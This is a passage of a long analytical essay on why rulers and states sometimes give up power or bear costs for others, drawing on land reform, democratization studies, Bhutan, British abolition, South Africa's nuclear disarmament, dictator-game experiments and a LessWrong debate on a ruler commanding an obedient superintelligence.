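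Findings from other countries are mixed. Kim and Lee (2025), in *Land Reform, Agricultural Productivity, and Human Capital Accumulation*, find that South Korea's 1950 reform raised farm productivity and school enrolment more in areas that had had more tenants. Kitamura's *Tillers of Prosperity* finds that new owners in Japan used more machinery and earned more, and that more of their children moved to the cities. Kawagoe (1999), in *Agricultural land reform in postwar Japan*, doubts that the reform caused the postwar growth in farming. *The Fable of Land Reform* argues that the reform slowed productivity growth, because renting out land had been a practical way for wealthier villagers to finance poorer ones.

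Redistributing private land in Taiwan does not appear to have raised output. If it didn't, tenants gained only what landlords lost. Tenants still gained a great deal, but the reform was less mutually beneficial than its admirers have claimed.

### Why the ownership figures differ

Anyone comparing accounts of these reforms will find very different figures for how many farmers became owners.

| Source | What it measures | Before | After |
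|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang and colleagues | Share of Japan's farmland worked by its owners | 51% | 89% |
| Ladejinsky | Share of Japan's farmland worked by its owners | 54% | 92% |
| Chiang and colleagues | Share of Taiwan's farmland worked by its owners | 59% | 90% |
| Ladejinsky | Share of Taiwan's farmland worked by its owners | 60% | 85% |
| Kim and Wang | Share of households owning all their land, median Taiwanese township | 32% | 64% |

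The figures for Taiwan disagree mostly because some count land and others count households. A family that owns nine-tenths of its farm and rents the rest adds mostly to the owner-worked land, but it does not count as a household that owns all its land. Kim and Wang's figures also run to 1961, by which time they report that tenants had fallen from 36.3% to 21.5% of Taiwanese households.

Chiang and colleagues say the 1953 reform transferred 139,249 acres, but the figure matches Kim and Wang's only if it is in hectares, which are about two and a half times as large.

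### Why so few governments did the same

American support was not enough to make land reform succeed in the Philippines. Chiang and colleagues cite research showing that powerful landowning families influenced legislators and weakened both the reform laws and their enforcement. In 1963 President Diosdado Macapagal signed a new land code and called it an "Act of Emancipation". Ladejinsky wrote the next year that it followed 25 years of failures. He had visited tenants in Pampanga, one of the country's main rice provinces, who told him they had little to sell and little to buy.

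The political scientist Michael Albertus thinks this is the usual pattern. In the introduction to *Autocracy and Redistribution* (2015), he argues that governments redistribute the most land under dictatorship, and that democracy has often protected large landowners. Peasant pressure rarely produces redistribution by itself, though it can influence who benefits once a government has decided to act.

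Albertus argues that redistribution usually requires a split between the rulers and the landed elite. Rulers who do not depend on landlords can take their land to destroy a potential rival and show loyalty to their own supporters. They also need to be free of courts, legislatures and officials who could block them. His *A Cross-National Analysis of Land Reform in Latin America* (2015) tests this argument on Latin American countries, but the argument also fits Japan and Taiwan well. Neither MacArthur nor Chiang Kai-shek relied on local landlords, and no local court or parliament could easily stop them.

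*The political economy of land reform enactments* (Bhattacharya, Mitra and Ulubasoglu, 2019) reaches a more favourable conclusion about democracy. It covers 372 major land reforms in 165 countries between 1900 and 2010 and finds that a transition to democracy made reforms meant to help the poor more likely. Transitions to autocracy also seemed to make them more likely, but that result appeared mainly in instrumental-variable estimates.

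Both findings can be true. Albertus mostly studies reforms that take land from large owners, while Bhattacharya and colleagues count a wider range of reforms and look at what happens when a political system changes. A new democracy may pass laws to help poor farmers and still be less willing or able than a dictatorship to expropriate landlords. Japan fits both accounts because it was becoming a democracy under a foreign general whom its parliament could not overrule.

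### Which conditions were present

Cost borne by others was by far the most important of the seven conditions, because it let the occupation and the Kuomintang be generous to tenants at little expense to themselves.

The Kuomintang faced serious threats in Taiwan from a communist army across the strait and from a population it had recently massacred. The danger was more distant in Japan, where the Communists won only four of 468 seats in the 1947 election. The Kuomintang also needed farmers' cooperation and rice more than the Americans occupying Japan did.

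The Americans expected their power in Japan to end with the occupation, so they wanted changes that would outlast it. The reforms were fairly binding because a later government could undo them only by taking land back from millions of families. Safe exit hardly mattered, since the Americans were going home anyway and the Kuomintang did not give up power in 1953. Ladejinsky and Fearey acted at least partly from conviction, but they could succeed only because MacArthur agreed with them and did not have to placate landlords.

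Both reforms weakened a landlord class that could have organised opposition and gave many more people a reason to prefer the existing government, without reducing the power of those who ordered them.

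## How often rulers give up power by choice, and at what cost

Washington and Juan Carlos are famous because they gave up power. Historians rarely celebrate a general who kept his army or a king who changed nothing, so a list of well-known cases leaves out nearly all the refusals. This is selection on the outcome, and it means the list can't show how often dominant actors share power or which conditions make them more likely to.

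Studying only the rulers who gave up power cannot show whether a safe exit made them more likely to do so. Suppose 1,000 rulers could have given up power, ten did, and eight of those ten had a safe exit. If 800 of the 1,000 had a safe exit, then 1% of the rulers with one gave up power (8 of 800), and so did 1% of those without (2 of 200). If only 100 of the 1,000 had one, the figures are 8% (8 of 100) and about 0.2% (2 of 900), so rulers with a safe exit were far more likely to give up power.

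One remedy is to count every case of a certain kind instead of just the memorable ones. The most thorough such count covers democratization.

### Treisman's count of democratizations

Treisman started with 316 episodes since 1800 in which a country became much more democratic by at least one of eight definitions. Some definitions require a large rise on a scale from autocracy to democracy. Others require a country to cross a threshold, such as holding competitive elections in which all men can vote, and the rest require both. He dropped 46 episodes because he could find no democratic reform behind the change. His appendix gives the example of Chile in 1909, where more men qualified to vote because more had learned to read. That left 270 episodes. Each definition covers between 51 and 183 of them.

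He wrote a summary of each episode, drawing on more than 2,000 histories, memoirs, diaries, newspapers and other sources. He then judged how well the evidence fitted five theories, in which rulers choose democracy to head off a revolution, motivate soldiers, reduce patronage, win votes from a rival faction or end a long deadlock by compromise. He graded each answer from "very probably no" to "very probably yes" and based his main results on the top two grades.

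The tests are demanding. To fit Acemoglu and Robinson's theory of revolution, an episode needs protests over economic demands, new political rights for the protesters, and a credible transfer of money that persuades them to stop. Histories mention popular unrest in 75% to 84% of episodes, but only 4% to 6% meet all these conditions. Often the protesters overthrew the ruler, and his successors held the elections. War was similarly common but was seldom the reason for reform. Compromise after a deadlock was the best fit, at 12% to 24% of episodes.

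Between 22% and 39% of episodes fit at least one of the five theories, depending on the definition of democratization. In 67% to 85% of episodes, the ruler or his associates made at least one mistake that contributed to democratization.

### What counts as a mistake

Treisman calls a choice a mistake if a better one was feasible, judged by the real odds, not the ruler's beliefs. In an essay for the magazine Asterisk, he gives the example of a ruler who picks a policy with a 10% chance of saving his regime when another has a 20% chance. A ruler who reasons perfectly from false reports can therefore make a mistake. A ruler who loses a sensible gamble has not made a mistake, nor has one who steps down to avoid bloodshed or because he expects to win a free election.

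King Louis-Philippe of France made a clear mistake in 1848 when he refused to extend the vote from about 0.5% of the population to 0.8%. Crowds were in the streets, and the man he had just asked to form a government had begged him to do it. Louis-Philippe soon had to flee to England. Augusto Pinochet of Chile lost a plebiscite in 1988 that he had called because he was certain he would win.

Mistakes are easy to find in hindsight. Treisman's ten types of mistake include conceding too much or too little and repressing too much or too little, so after a regime has fallen, at least one is likely to seem to apply. He tried to guard against this by naming a better option that the ruler could have taken, and he rejected about 7% of the supposed mistakes because avoiding them might have required a different earlier history.

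A research assistant also judged 14 of the episodes independently. Treisman and the assistant each attributed 12 of the 14 to mistakes, though not all the same 12. They agreed less about what the mistakes were. For instance, they agreed in only half of these episodes on whether the ruler had needlessly alienated his civilian allies. Treisman's evidence that rulers made mistakes is therefore stronger than his evidence about which mistakes they made.

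### Why the percentages overlap

The two sets of figures can add up to more than 100% because a ruler may blunder first and make a deliberate choice later. Pinochet, for example, lost his plebiscite and then negotiated protections for the armed forces. Treisman sees the same sequence in Spain's transition.

Treisman's averages across the eight definitions imply the following breakdown.

| Average share of episodes | At least one mistake | No clear mistake | Total |
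|---|---|---|---|
| Fits a theory of deliberate choice | 19% | 10% | 29% |
| Fits none of the five theories | 55% | 16% | 71% |
| Total | 74% | 26% | 100% |

The 10% who acted as one of the theories predicts, without first making a mistake, most closely match the calculating rulers in those theories. That share ranges from 6% to 15%, depending on the definition. Most of the 16% also chose reform, but for other reasons, such as foreign pressure or occupation. In a few episodes, opponents overthrew a ruler who had made no obvious mistake.

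Treisman classifies 23% of democratizations on average as deliberate, meaning that the ruler announced reform before anyone replaced him and made no clear mistake. Some of these choices, such as those made under foreign occupation, were hardly voluntary. Deliberate reform has become rarer. Mistakes contributed to 59% of democratizations up to 1926 and to 79% of those since 1963.

### From transitions to a rate

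Treisman's data cannot show how often rulers choose to share power, because they cover only episodes that ended with a more democratic government. They leave out dictators who considered reform, refused and died in office, as well as those who made the same mistakes as Louis-Philippe and survived. The 23% is therefore a share of democratizations, not of rulers. Treisman makes no general claim about what causes regimes to change.

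*Episodes of liberalization in autocracies* (Wilson, Medzihorsky and colleagues, 2022) uses yearly democracy scores to find every substantial political opening in an autocracy from 1900 to 2019, whether or not it led to democracy. Of 383 openings, 145 reached democracy, 226 failed and 12 were still under way. More than half of the failures ended in a return to harsher rule, and most of the others stalled at government-controlled elections.

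These openings took place over 13,964 country-years of autocracy, so an autocracy had one about every 36 years on average, and one that led to democracy about every 96 years. If Treisman's 23% also applied to these cases, a deliberate democratization would happen about once in 400 years of autocratic rule, or under roughly one ruler in 40 with an average reign of ten years. This estimate is rough because the two studies cover different periods and define democracy differently. It also treats every reign as a chance to share power, although many rulers may never have seriously considered it.

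Wilson and colleagues also compared autocracies that opened politically with those that did not. Several familiar factors helped predict whether an opening would lead to democracy, but none explained why openings began. The first decision to share power is therefore harder to predict than whether it will lead to democracy.

Other work suggests that few governments give up power undisturbed. In Democracy Paradox's *Michael Miller on the Unexpected Paths to Democratization* (2021), Miller says that roughly 100 of 139 transitions since 1800 closely followed a major violent event, such as a coup, civil war or assassination. In most of these cases, the people who began the violence were fighting for power, not democracy. Miller's *Shock to the System* adds a second route, in which an established ruling party introduces democracy through elections and later regains power. The two routes account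 for more than nine in ten transitions, which leaves fewer than one in ten where rulers faced no violent shock and their party never returned to power.

### Taiwan's opening

Taiwan took the second route. The Kuomintang had governed it under martial law since 1949, but by the 1980s the party's position was weakening. Taiwan had lost China's seat at the United Nations in 1971 and American diplomatic recognition in 1979. In 1984 gangsters working with Taiwan's military intelligence service murdered a government critic in California, which further damaged relations with Washington.

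In September 1986 opponents of Taiwan's government founded the Democratic Progressive Party, although new parties were illegal. President Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Chiang Kai-shek, let them go ahead, and he ended martial law the following July. After he died in January 1988, his successor, Lee Teng-hui, continued the reforms. Legislators elected on the mainland in the 1940s had to retire in 1991. Voters in Taiwan elected the whole legislature in 1992 and the president in 1996.

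Slater and Wong argue that the party conceded democracy from a position of strength. In a review of their later book, *From Development to Democracy*, Hanelt (2023) calls Taiwan the clearest of their cases.

The Kuomintang had good reason to expect both victory and stability after reform. It could take credit for decades of rapid growth, owned large businesses and had a strong local organisation. Taiwan had held local elections since the early 1950s and elections for some national seats since 1969. The party won about 70% of the vote in the legislative elections of 1983 and 1986. These results are better evidence of its leaders' expectations than its later victories are, because the leaders knew the results when they decided to reform. But the party won those elections under martial law, when it controlled television and faced no legal opposition party of any size, so a fair contest was still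 a risk.

The party stayed in power for more than a decade after taking this risk. Its vote fell to about 53% in 1992, still enough for a majority, and Lee won the presidency in 1996 with 54%. In 2000 the party split and its candidate came third with 23%. It regained the presidency in 2008.

Treisman instead groups Lee with Juan Carlos and Mikhail Gorbachev, as leaders who undermined a system their colleagues had trusted them to preserve. Furious party veterans had Lee expelled after he left office. The change of 1992 qualifies as a democratization under all eight of Treisman's definitions, but the change of 1986 to 1987 qualifies under only one. Slater and Wong's explanation may therefore fit Chiang's first steps better than Lee's later ones. Chiang allowed competition that his party could expect to survive, while Lee took it further than many in the party wanted.

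It is also somewhat unclear how free the party was to refuse. Gammon (2023), in *Dictating democratisation*, notes that protests in Taiwan and South Korea forced rulers to choose between reform and a crackdown that might have caused more unrest. The Kuomintang could probably have kept martial law for some years, since it had the army and most of the vote, but the risks of doing so were growing.

### Strong parties that refused

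Slater and Wong's book is more useful than a list of successes because it includes cases where rulers refused to democratize. It compares twelve Asian cases, six of which democratized. Two of these, Thailand and Myanmar, later abandoned the attempt after conservatives found they could not compete.

In their view, China refused in 1989 because the Communist Party was too weak to expect to win. Malaysia's ruling party refused in 1998, when it was still strong, and suppressed a protest movement instead. It governed for another twenty years before losing an election. Singapore's People's Action Party is strong enough to expect to win a fully open contest, but it has not loosened its controls much. Its share of the vote fell to 61% in 2020, which might have been a warning, and recovered to nearly 66% in 2025.

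These refusals show that strength does not reliably lead to sharing. They also reveal a weakness in the theory, which says that a party should concede just after its power peaks. Nobody can be sure when the peak was until later, so a defender of the theory can always explain a strong party's refusal by saying that it had not yet received a clear enough warning.

Kavasoglu (2020), in *Autocratic Ruling Parties During Regime Transitions*, tested the role of party strength more widely, using data on 161 ruling parties between 1970 and 2015. He found that the kinds of organisation that help a party stay in power can also help its leaders carry out substantial democratic reforms from above. This supports Slater and Wong, but it concerns parties whose political systems were already changing, so it does not show that strong parties are more likely to begin such a change.

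Rulers can also give up power gradually without being confident or making a mistake. *Preemptive multipartism and democratic transitions* (Skigin and Pérez-Liñán, 2025) models a ruling party that decides how many seats in the legislature to allow its opponents. Suppose the opponents would win 60% of the seats in a free election. They could force one by revolting, but the revolt would hurt them as much as losing 25% of the seats, so they will settle for 35%. Repression hurts the ruling party as much as losing 15% of the seats. If it concedes 35%, it is left with the equivalent of 65 − 15 = 50%, which is better than the 40% it would win in a free election.

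The opponents then use their seats to organise, and the share they would lose by revolting falls to 10%. They now want 50% of the seats, which would leave the ruling party with 50 − 15 = 35. The party does better by holding a free election, which gives it 40. Under this model, a party gives up its dictatorship once it loses more from repression than its opponents would lose from a revolt.

Each decision is the best available at the time, even if the party can see where it may lead. Skigin and Pérez-Liñán tested the idea on Latin American dictatorships from 1945 to 2010 and found that those with more parties in the legislature were more likely to democratize. Some of the excessive concessions that Treisman classifies as mistakes may therefore have been rational. But he finds such mistakes in only 8% to 12% of episodes, so reclassifying all of them would leave most of his result intact.

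### Britain and the slave trade

Self-interest explains much of what happened in Taiwan, but it seems to explain much less of Britain's campaign against the slave trade. In the late eighteenth century, British ships carried more enslaved Africans across the Atlantic than those of any other country, and Britain's Caribbean colonies depended on slave labour to grow sugar. Parliament banned the British trade in 1807. For the next sixty years Britain also tried to stop other countries' slave trading, using naval patrols, payments to Spain and Portugal, and eventually force against Brazil.

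In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimate that about 5,000 Britons died in Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade, which cost an average of 1.8% of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. They consider it the most expensive moral action by any state in modern history. For comparison, the United Nations asks rich countries to give 0.7% of their income in foreign aid, and most give less.

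The navy accounts for only a small part of the estimated cost. Parliament also paid slave owners £20 million when it abolished slavery itself in the 1830s. That was about 40% of a year's government spending, but spread over the sixty years it comes to less than 0.1% of national income a year. Most of the estimate is indirect losses, such as more expensive sugar and lost trade, as British colonies fell behind competitors that still imported slaves. Estimating these losses requires guessing how the colonies would otherwise have fared, so the total is much less certain than the cost of the ships.

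The historian Eric Williams gave the best-known argument that Britain abolished its slave trade out of self-interest. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), he argued that the sugar colonies were in decline and that an industrialising Britain no longer needed them. But Seymour Drescher showed in *Econocide* (1977) that the colonies were still growing and valuable in 1807, when Parliament banned the trade.

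The argument from self-interest is stronger for what Britain did after it banned the slave trade. Once British planters could no longer import slaves, they wanted their foreign competitors to face the same restriction. The campaign against the foreign trade also gave the navy reasons to search foreign ships and intervene on the African coast, where Britain annexed Lagos in 1861.

This explains some of the suppression, but not the original ban, which created the planters' disadvantage. Repealing the ban would have been a cheaper way to help them. It also doesn't easily explain what Parliament did in the middle of the century. In 1846 Parliament voted to phase out the higher duties on foreign sugar, including sugar grown by slaves. This helped consumers but hurt the planters, so a parliament guided by the planters' interests would have kept the duties. Yet four years later the House of Commons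 voted 232 to 154 against a motion to withdraw from the naval campaign, even though bringing the ships home would have served taxpayers and consumers.

Kaufmann and Pape attribute Britain's action against slavery mostly to religion and domestic politics. Many abolitionists were evangelical Anglicans or Dissenters (Protestants outside the established church). They thought slavery was a national sin and cared at least as much about purifying Britain as about helping Africans. The abolitionists were a minority, but at several points the main political factions were so evenly balanced that ministers needed their support. Ministers could win it by acting against slavery, whatever they privately thought of the cause.

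The people who made the decision also sacrificed little themselves. Planters and merchants lost business, sailors died of fever, and most of the consumers who paid more for sugar could not vote. Britain shared no power with the people it was helping. It used its control of the sea to impose its policy on other countries, and freed slaves in its colonies had to work for their former owners as unpaid "apprentices" until 1838. The campaign is good evidence that a dominant state can make large sacrifices for outsiders, but not that it will give them a say.

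### Bhutan's royal elections

The king of Bhutan, by contrast, gave up power over his own subjects. Jigme Singye Wangchuck inherited a nearly absolute monarchy in 1972, at 16. In 1998 he handed day-to-day government to ministers elected by the National Assembly and asked the Assembly to accept a rule letting it remove him by a two-thirds vote. He ordered the drafting of a constitution in 2001 and abdicated in favour of his son in December 2006, at 51.

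Many Bhutanese told the king they did not want elections. The government held a practice election in 2007 with four imaginary parties, each named after a colour. Druk Yellow, which stood for traditional values and had the king's colour, won 46 of 47 seats. In the real election of March 2008, a party led by former royal ministers won 45 of 47. The opposition won the next election, in 2013, and took office peacefully.

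The strongest self-interested explanation is that Bhutan's king shared power while he was popular to protect the dynasty before anyone threatened it. In Nepal, a Maoist revolt began in 1996, King Gyanendra seized full power in 2005, and an elected assembly abolished the monarchy in 2008. India had absorbed the kingdom of Sikkim in 1975, after unrest against its ruler. Bhutan's constitution leaves the monarch as head of state and supreme commander of the armed forces, with a role in many senior appointments.

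The explanation is plausible, but the king went further than it required. He could have allowed an elected government without giving parliament a way to remove him. The constitution requires a king to retire at 65 and lets parliament begin proceedings to depose him for serious misconduct, which then go to a referendum. He also abdicated about 14 years before reaching the retirement age. He argued that a country should not depend on the chance that a good ruler's heir will also be good, and that it was best to change the system while the country was at peace. The first reason concerns his subjects' welfare, while the second is compatible with either motive.

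The absence of popular demand is less impressive than it looks, because the king shared power generously only after the people most likely to use it against him had gone. In 1990 members of Bhutan's Nepali-speaking minority held large demonstrations for civil and political rights. The government treated the demonstrations as a threat to the nation, and over the next few years around 100,000 people fled or were forced out of a country of well under a million. Most were in refugee camps in Nepal when Bhutan voted in 2008.

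### South Africa's nuclear weapons

South Africa is the only country to have built nuclear weapons and then given them all up. It had six, with a seventh unfinished, when F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989. He soon decided to end the programme, and technicians had dismantled the bombs by mid-1991. South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that July and allowed international inspections. De Klerk first told the public about the bombs in March 1993.

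He said that South Africa no longer needed the bombs. It had built them while fighting in Angola, where Cuba had about 50,000 troops and the Soviet Union supplied arms. Under a settlement in December 1988, the Cubans would leave and neighbouring Namibia would become independent, and the Cold War was ending. The bombs had also become an obstacle to restoring normal trade and diplomatic relations.

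This explains why the weapons were worth little, but not why de Klerk destroyed them. Britain and France also lost their main enemy when the Cold War ended, and both kept nuclear weapons as insurance. De Klerk did not bargain publicly for anything in exchange, though a purely calculating government might have.

Many people suspect that de Klerk did not want the African National Congress to inherit the bombs. He denied it, but that motive would explain why his government dismantled them so quickly and secretly and destroyed the designs as well. It does not fully fit the evidence, because the government kept roughly 200 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which its successors inherited. In early 1990 de Klerk was also hoping for an agreement that would leave white South Africans a large share of power, so he did not yet know who would control the arsenal.

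The vanished threat, the wish to end isolation and the likely change of government explain nearly everything about de Klerk's decision. Conviction may have made it easier, but this case offers the least evidence of sacrifice of the three, because he would probably have soon lost the bombs to his opponents anyway.

De Klerk gave up far more when he negotiated an end to white rule in South Africa. Treisman considers the 1994 transition the one case that "very probably" fits the theory that elites share power to prevent a revolution. The white government had reason to fear worsening unrest, and the settlement explicitly included redistribution.

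### Which conditions were present

| Condition | Taiwan's democratization | Britain and the slave trade | Bhutan's elections | South Africa's bombs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Moderate and growing | Little | Distant | Foreign threat fading, domestic threat serious |
| Expected decline | Strong | Weak | Possible in the long run | Strong |
| Need for cooperation | American support and public consent | Abolitionists' votes; other countries' treaties | Limited | Trade and diplomatic relations |
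| Means of binding | Elections and constitutional changes | Laws and treaties | A written constitution | Dismantling, a treaty and inspections |
| Safe exit | Strong | Britain kept its power | Strong; the dynasty kept the throne | Strong conventional army |
| Cost borne by others | Partly | Largely | Little of the king's own loss | Partly, by the next government |
| Reputation or conviction | Some | Strong | Probably strong | Reputation more than conviction |

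None of these actors put its own survival at much risk. The Kuomintang kept its money and organisation, Britain its navy, Bhutan's royal family its throne and South Africa the strongest army in the region. These cases too are famous successes, so the table cannot show that safety causes actors to share power, but it shows how little evidence there is of anyone sharing power without being safe.

Bhutan is the best evidence that one ruler's conviction can matter, because nobody could have forced the king to give up as much power as he did. In Britain, conviction changed policy largely because ministers needed the votes of the people who held it. A faction with secure control of Parliament could have ignored them.

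## Experiments on sharing when nothing compels it

The king of Bhutan gave up more than anyone could have forced him to, but few rulers have been so free to choose. Experimenters can create this freedom on a small scale by giving one person complete control over a sum of money. Nobody threatens him, he needs nothing from anyone, and he keeps whatever he doesn't share. Of the seven conditions, only conviction and concern for his reputation still give him a reason to share.

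### The dictator game

In the dictator game, an experimenter gives one person some money, often about $10, and asks how much of it to give to a stranger, who has to accept the decision. In the ultimatum game the stranger can refuse, which leaves both with nothing, so a player may offer a decent share for fear of a refusal. A dictator doesn't face that risk, so one who cares only about money will keep all of it.

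Engel's *Dictator games* (2011) combined the results of more than a hundred experiments. Dictators gave away 28% of the money on average. About 36% gave nothing, 17% split the money equally and 5% gave everything. Those who gave anything gave more than 40% on average.

Players in ultimatum games offer a stranger about 40% of the money. The stranger's power to refuse adds around twelve percentage points, so players would give most of that amount even if the stranger couldn't refuse.

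### Earned money, anonymity and taking

The 28% figure depends heavily on how experimenters set up the game. In most versions, the dictator did nothing to earn the money. The economist Todd Cherry found that 26% of dictators who were given their money behaved selfishly, compared with 76% of those who had earned it.

Dictators may also give because someone is watching. Even if the stranger never learns who they are, the experimenter usually does. In the 1990s, Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues ran a version in which the experimenter couldn't tell what each dictator gave. Dictators took an envelope of banknotes and blank slips to a private spot, removed some of the notes and left slips in their place, so that the envelope's thickness didn't show how much they had taken. About 40% still gave something.

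*Hardnose the Dictator* (Cherry, Shogren and Frykblom, 2002) combined both changes by having dictators earn money answering quiz questions and then divide it in complete anonymity. This time 95% kept everything.

List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, let some dictators take money as well as give it. He gave each student volunteer $5, and gave each dictator another $5 to keep or share in steps of 50 cents. In the standard version, dictators could only give, and 17 of 24 gave something. A second group could also take $1 from the other player, and a third could take up to $5. A fourth group could also take up to $5, but both players had first earned their money by sorting mail for half an hour.

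| Experiment | Money | Could the dictator take? | Share who gave something |
|---|---|---|---|
| List, standard game | Given | No | 71% |
| List, small take | Given | Up to $1 | 35% |
| List, large take | Given | Up to $5 | 10% |
| List, earned money | Earned | Up to $5 | 6% |
| Hoffman and colleagues, full anonymity | Given | No | About 40% |
| Cherry and colleagues, full anonymity | Earned | No | About 5% |

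The share of givers halved when dictators could also take $1. This is surprising, because someone who gives $2 to make the split fairer should still prefer that to giving nothing. List thinks that keeping everything looks completely selfish when the only other choice is to give, but fairly decent when the dictator could have taken money. On this view, many dictators cared more about not looking greedy, to others or to themselves, than about the stranger's income.

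Engel found that the option to take had no significant effect on giving. Zhang and Ortmann rechecked Engel's analysis in 2014 and confirmed most of it, but they found that the option substantially reduced giving.

A person with decisive AI power would resemble the least generous players in these games. He would probably believe he had earned his position, and he could take whatever others had without being punished. But earning money also made List's players less willing to take from each other. Half of the dictators who could take up to $5 took at least $4.50 when the money was a gift, but when both players had worked for it, 66% neither gave nor took anything.

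### Leaders whose power grows

A dictator's power is fixed in these games, but Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) varied it in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*. In their first experiment, they randomly assigned 162 Swiss business students to lead either one or three other students in the same room. Each leader chose once, anonymously, how to pay everyone.

By default, the leader received slightly more than each follower. He could give up 10 points to raise each follower's pay by 20, or gain 50 points by reducing his followers' combined pay by 60. Some leaders had a fourth option, which gained them 150 points and reduced their followers' combined pay by 180. The last two options left the group as a whole with less. The table gives the estimated chance that a leader chose one of them.

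| | One follower | Three followers |
|---|---|---|
| Three options | 39% | 61% |
| Four options | 59% | 78% |

Bendahan and colleagues conclude that power corrupts, but their design allows a simpler explanation. The followers' total loss was the same however many followers there were, so when a leader took the extra 50 points, a single follower lost 60 points but three followers lost only 20 each. Some leaders may have found the smaller individual losses easier to justify. The fourth option also tripled the reward for being selfish, so some leaders who accepted it may have been just as selfish before but had not been offered enough.

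The second experiment tested whether leaders would break their own rules. Before anyone became a leader, the students said what a responsible leader would choose. Only 3% picked the selfish option, and the experimenters told everyone the result. The 168 leaders then made 15 decisions in three stages. After the first stage, 72 of them received two more followers, and after the second, those 72 could also choose the very selfish option.

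Among leaders who had not endorsed the selfish option, 47% of those with little power never used it in the last two stages, compared with 19% of those with more power. The high-power group was already slightly more selfish in the first stage, before its power grew, so part of this gap may be chance. The change over time is more convincing. The estimated chance that a high-power leader would be selfish in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20% to 25% and then 39%, while it stayed near 14% for low-power leaders. Leaders who scored high on a personality test for honesty behaved better at first, but greater power affected them about as much as it affected everyone else.

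*Does power corrupt the mind?* (Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues, 2019) repeated the one-decision design with 445 students, 177 of them leaders. Leaders with the fourth option again made more self-serving choices. Leaders with more followers reasoned about moral dilemmas in a less principled way, but there was only suggestive evidence that this made them more selfish. The firmest result across both studies is that people take more when they are able to, while the evidence that having more followers changes a leader's character is weaker.

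### Older claims about power

In many older experiments, researchers asked volunteers to remember a time when they had power, or told them to play a manager, instead of giving them real power. Giurge and colleagues warn that such instructions can reveal what the researcher expects, and that volunteers may then act accordingly.

Some well-known results from this period did not hold up when others repeated the experiments. A 2010 experiment on 42 people reported that standing in an expansive "power pose" changed hormone levels and made people take more risks. In 2015 a team led by Eva Ranehill repeated the experiment with 200 people, who felt more powerful but showed neither change. Another influential study found that people who remember being powerful become worse at seeing someone else's point of view. The Many Labs 3 project repeated one of that study's experiments at 20 universities and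 found no such effect. Bendahan and colleagues cited the original study as one reason to expect power to corrupt.

*The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined 106 results from 48 papers, covering 14,871 people. On average, making people feel powerful had no significant effect on how much they helped others. Feeling powerful increased helping by three-quarters of a standard deviation when other people could see it, and reduced it by about a third of a standard deviation when nobody could, though the reduction could be due to chance. Feeling powerful also made people more helpful when a request stressed the benefit to the helper, but not when it stressed the benefit to others.

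This pattern suggests that powerful people help in order to be admired, but it comes from only the 23 of 106 results that specified whether anyone could see the behaviour. The appendix also lists several negative effects with entirely positive confidence intervals, which suggests that someone reversed the signs of the effects but not of the intervals.

Researchers have also revised the related claim that rich people behave more selfishly. BBC Science Focus' *Here's how the powerful lose touch with reality, according to neuroscience* repeats the claims that powerful people take cookies meant for others and that BMW drivers are worse at respecting pedestrians. *Social class and prosociality* (2025), by Junhui Wu and colleagues, combined 1,106 results from 471 studies. People of higher social class were slightly more generous and cooperative, as Kara-Yakoubian (2025) reports in *Wealthier people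 are slightly more prosocial according to large meta-analysis*. The correlations were only about 0.06, so class explains less than 1% of the differences between people, and wealth is not the same as power over others.

*Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status* (2025) reports that raising people's power makes them more helpful than raising their status does, even when helping does nothing for their own standing. The evidence supports the claim that many people with control over others' money use it for themselves, especially when the gain is large, but psychologists have not shown that power makes people selfish in general.

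### The debate over a single ruler

In 2026 the AI alignment researcher Seth Herd and a writer who goes by cousin_it debated what would happen if one person commanded an obedient superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. They exchanged private drafts for about a month, each revising to answer the other, then published the result on the forum LessWrong.

Herd thinks that most people wish others more good than harm, and that past rulers behaved worse than secure rulers would. A king who lost his throne might expect his enemies to torture him and his family, so he had reason to be ruthless. Herd attributes much of the other suffering rulers caused to greed and bad information. King Leopold II of Belgium brutalised the Congo for its rubber. A Soviet regional chief promised to triple meat production and had so many animals slaughtered that he crippled output in later years.

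A ruler with an obedient superintelligence would have no rivals to fear and no need for anybody's labour or land. He could ask for the truth and get it. Generosity would also cost him little. If machines made the world economy a thousand times larger, he could give away 1% of it, which would be ten times what the whole world produces today.

Herd therefore believes that "secure power probably purifies". He expects an ordinary ruler to grow wiser over decades or centuries as the ruler listens to critics and asks the AI whether they are right. He puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90% to 99%. He would prefer that nobody build such an AI until people understand the dangers better, but he fears widely distributed superintelligence more than a single ruler. If millions of people could use AI to invent weapons, the world would need a defence against each weapon.

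cousin_it replies that subjects have usually fared worse the less power they had. Leopold treated Belgians well while his agents were terrorising the Congolese, so his temperament cannot explain the difference. This is a good argument against relying on a ruler's character, but it does not settle the dispute, because Leopold also had more to gain from mistreating the Congolese. cousin_it adds that people a ruler doesn't need are not safe either. The early United States had little use for Native Americans' labour and drove them off their land. Herd's answer is that settlers wanted the land, whereas a ruler with whole galaxies would not need to take anyone's.

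Even then, cousin_it thinks the ruler might not spend his surplus on existing people. He could create new beings he liked better, or force everybody to follow his religion. Like Moorhouse and MacAskill, cousin_it expects a ruler to choose an AI that agrees with him. Herd says a ruler would have to ask for flattery explicitly and would remember having done so. But he concedes that people tend to avoid those who raise painful questions, and that a ruler might order his AI not to raise them.

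His human critics might not be reliable either. In *Normative Acceptance of Power Abuse* (2025), experimenters created small communities in which one person could punish the others. Almost everyone thought it wrong for that person to contribute too little to the group while forcing others to contribute more. But powerless people who had been treated this way thought it less wrong than those who had not.

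### Whether comfort improves people

Several commenters doubted that security would lead to moral growth. One argued that people often improve because something is wrong with their lives, and that a ruler who could have any pleasure on request might never feel the need to improve. The commenter compared such a ruler to a three-year-old whose every wish comes true and who never faces a difficulty he didn't ask for.

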